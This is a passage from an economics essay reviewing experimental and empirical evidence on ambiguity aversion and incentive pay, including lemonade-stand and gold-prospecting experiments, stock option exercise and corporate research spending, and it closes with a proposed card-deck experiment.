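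Confusion might explain some of these premiums. Students' premium for the two-stage bet with the 25 and 75 per cent decks was €1.40, even though they could have worked out that the odds were even. Aydogan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 84 risk professionals at an actuarial congress. The actuaries showed no detectable dislike of two-stage risk, but their combined premium for ambiguity and misspecification was 13.1 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the students. The combined premium was 11.2 per cent in an online version with 740 participants. Each of them saw only one of the three middle kinds of deck, so contrast between the decks could not have produced the result.

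Not everyone dislikes unknown odds. About 20 per cent of the Bocconi students behaved as expected utility predicts, and another 8 per cent reacted only to the number of stages. The remaining 72 per cent treated ambiguity or misspecification differently from risk, but some of them liked unknown odds while others avoided them. The reported figures also imply that about a third of the students valued the fully unknown deck the same as the known one. A laboratory that paid every scientist an ambiguity premium would therefore waste money on many of them.

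Average robust control, the criterion Mudekereza uses, implies no misspecification premium for the all-red and all-black decks, because each listed model makes the outcome certain and relative entropy puts an infinite penalty on any departure from a certain outcome. Yet the students paid €0.50. Extra ambiguity from the unlisted decks doesn't explain this either. No deck can be worse than one with no winning cards, so a maxmin student's value would stay the same. A student using the smooth criterion should even prefer the longer list, because decks of mixed colours are less extreme. The experiment therefore supports a separate dislike of incomplete lists, but not the formula behind the ceiling on incentives.

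The formula also fits larger stakes less well. If students valued money linearly, the €0.37 premium for the 25 and 75 per cent decks implies a λ of just under 0.01 per euro. The actuaries bet for €200, and at those stakes the same λ implies a misspecification premium of about 35 per cent of the expected payoff. Their actual premium, for ambiguity and misspecification together, was little more than a third of that. The comparison is rough, because the actuaries and students were different people and only one in ten actuaries was paid, but it suggests that the premium grows roughly in proportion to the stakes, as it does under maxmin. If so, large bonuses work better than a λ estimated from small bets would suggest.

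### Incentive pay and exploration

Unlike betting on cards, the task in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) involved effort and an employer. Subjects ran a simulated lemonade stand for twenty rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe and price that had worked in the business district. The most profitable location was the school, which needed a very different recipe. Some subjects received a fixed wage, some half the profits from every round, and some half the profits from the last ten rounds only. The last scheme follows Manso's recommendation to tolerate early failure and reward later success.

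| Pay scheme | Subjects | Early choices outside the business district | Subjects at the school in the final round | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Share of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 96 |
| Share of later profits | 47 | 82% | 80% | 111 |

Subjects might have taken the contract as a hint about whether exploring was worthwhile. To check, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 subjects both profit-sharing contracts and assigned each subject one of them by the roll of a die. The gap remained, with 69 per cent ending at the school under the later-profits contract and 39 per cent under the ordinary one. The threat of dismissal after poor early results also discouraged exploration. Among subjects who stayed on past the first ten rounds, 45 per cent ended at the school, compared with 65 per cent when the contract promised a payment on dismissal.

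These results show that the timing of pay matters, but ambiguity aversion may not be the reason. Ederer and Manso measured each subject's aversion to risk and to ambiguity after the task. Under the ordinary profit share, the more risk-averse half explored less and reached the school less often. The differences for ambiguity aversion were in the same direction but generally smaller, and some were not statistically significant. Either measure could also reflect another trait, such as reasoning ability. The task had more than six million possible combinations, so subjects may have distrusted any list of strategies they could think of, and a measure of ambiguity aversion might not detect that distrust.

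*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang 2025) is a registered repeat of the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry listed it as ongoing in March 2026, without results.

Ederer and Manso also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to the running example. Thirty subjects prospected for gold over two rounds. The first mountain yielded gold half the time. The second either always yielded gold or never did, so trying it once revealed which. Gold was worth 100, and prospecting cost the subject 0.25 on the first mountain and 0.75 on the second. Subjects received a tenth of the revenue, either from both rounds or from the second round only. In some cases, but not others, they knew the chance that the second mountain had gold. The table shows how many subjects tried the second mountain in the first round.

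| Pay scheme | Known 35% chance | Known 45% chance | Unknown chance (actually 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of both rounds | 9 | 18 | 11 |
| Share of second round only | 24 | 23 | 20 |

A risk-neutral subject who is paid a share of both rounds should try the second mountain if its chance of being rich is above about 38 per cent. Such a subject would try it if they thought rich and poor equally likely, but only 11 subjects did when the chance was unknown, compared with 18 when it was known to be 45 per cent. Ambiguity aversion would produce this pattern, but so would a guess that the chance was low, since the known chances in the other games were 5, 35 and 45 per cent. Ederer and Manso report no test of the difference, and with thirty subjects it could be luck.

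Paying only for the second round lowers the break-even chance to about 17 per cent, so a subject has to be much more pessimistic to give up exploring. Twenty subjects tried the second mountain under this scheme without knowing the chance. A maxmin subject who considered every chance from zero to one would have refused, so extreme caution was not the norm.

The gold experiment also shows that slight pessimism can be enough to stop an ordinary revenue share from inducing exploration. If the second mountain had a known 35 per cent chance of success, the share would have to rise from 10 to 27 per cent before a risk-neutral subject would explore. If he judged it as though the chance were one third or less, no share would be enough, because he earns the same share on either mountain and exploring would no longer raise the total gold he expects to find.

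Outside the laboratory, Izhakian and Yermack (2017), in *Risk, ambiguity, and the exercise of employee stock options*, studied when executives exercise their stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price and so reward success much as a bonus does. Executives held their options longer when the share price was more volatile, which preserves the options' value, but exercised them earlier when ambiguity was higher. This suggests that executives respond to ambiguity separately from risk, and that they value this kind of pay less when the odds are unclear. But the timing of exercise doesn't show whether they worked less or how much more the firm would have had to pay them.

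### Ambiguity and research spending

Coiculescu, Izhakian and Ravid (2023), in *Innovation Under Ambiguity and Risk*, looked for an effect on innovation itself. Their data cover American-listed firms from 1993 to 2016, with 66,733 quarterly observations of 2,746 firms for research spending and slightly smaller samples for patents and citations. Using share returns over five-minute intervals, they measured risk as the variation in returns and ambiguity as how much the probabilities of returns of each size vary from day to day.

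Firms facing more ambiguity spent less on research, applied for fewer patents and received fewer patent citations. High-tech firms were more sensitive to ambiguity than others, although they faced less of it. Greater risk was associated with more research spending but fewer patents and citations. The spending results therefore distinguish ambiguity from risk better than the patent results do.

It is less clear that aversion to ambiguity causes the decline. Coiculescu and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure ambiguity but not aversion to it. They also point out that a firm may delay investing because it expects to know more later, and a firm that didn't mind unknown odds could do the same. The data also don't show whose doubts matter. A firm might cut research because its scientists have become too expensive to motivate, or because its managers have lost confidence in the returns.

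The measure also can't test whether large bonuses are self-defeating. Its underlying theory assumes that ambiguity depends only on probabilities, so doubling the prize on a coin with unknown odds raises risk but leaves ambiguity unchanged. Under the multiplier criterion, however, a distrustful agent would become more pessimistic about winning when the prize is larger.

Even in theory, ambiguity aversion need not reduce innovation. *Is ambiguity aversion bad for innovation?* (Beauchene, 2019) models two firms that compete in research and then in selling the product. If the outcome in the product market is ambiguous, greater ambiguity aversion makes the firms more likely to invest in research, while greater risk aversion makes them less likely to. Data on both attitudes among rival firms could therefore help distinguish the two, but an average across industries may hide opposite effects in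 different industries.

### Founders who leave after succeeding

Mudekereza suggests that distrust may explain why firms sometimes replace founders after a success, and cites work by Noam Wasserman (2003) and by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx (2018). Wasserman studied 202 Internet firms and found that reaching critical milestones made a founder much more likely to lose the chief executive job.

Other explanations fit the same timing without requiring the founder to have lost faith in anything. A company that has finished its product may need someone who can manage a sales force, which the founder may never have done. A milestone may also bring in new investors, who gain enough control to install their own manager.

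The distrust account makes some predictions that the others don't. Replacement should be more common after successes that the founder's plan explains badly than after successes that went as planned. The founder should be reluctant to continue even for generous pay, so a founder who fights to stay is evidence against the account. And the successor should keep the original plan, whereas new investors might well change it. Testing these predictions would require a record of what founders believed before and after each milestone, not just a count of departures.

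Founders are also an awkward fit for the model, in which the principal designs the roadmap and trusts it while the agent doubts it. In a start-up, the founder would be the agent but usually designs the roadmap. Until someone measures founders' beliefs, the pattern of departures gives little reason to favor distrust over skills or investor control as the explanation.

### Separating distrust from risk aversion

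None of these studies measures how ambiguity or misspecification changes the smallest bonus that will get someone to take an unproven action. None tests whether there is a ceiling on incentives, or whether an unexplained success makes people more distrustful.

An experiment could combine the card decks with a simple contract. A subject either draws from a routine deck with a known 30 per cent chance of success or pays a fee of 1 to draw from a new deck. The experimenter offers a range of bonuses for success, and the treatments differ only in what the subject knows about the new deck. The table gives the smallest bonus that would get each kind of subject to choose the new deck.

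| Subject | Known 60% chance | 50% or 70%, unknown weights | 50% or 70% likely, other decks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (r = 0.2), follows expected utility | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Risk-neutral, judges by the worst listed model | 3.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Risk-neutral, accepts equal weights but distrusts incomplete lists (λ = 0.15) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.56 |

Risk aversion raises the bonus equally in every column, while the other two attitudes raise it only when the relevant doubt is present. The experimenter would also have to check that subjects expect the unlisted decks to average 60 per cent, because a lower expectation would raise the bonus in the last column even without distrust.

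The experiment can also test a much larger bonus. At a bonus of 15 (last column), the distrustful subject would go back to the routine deck, while the other two would still choose the new one. If hardly any subjects go back, the ceiling probably matters little in practice at those stakes.

The experimenter could test the effect of success by letting some subjects win with a new deck that was unlikely to win under the listed models, having others only read about the win, and then offering both groups the contract again. If the bonus they require rises only for those who experienced the win, replacing a successful scientist could work for the reason Mudekereza gives. If it rises equally for both groups, the newcomer will be as hard to motivate as the person he replaced.
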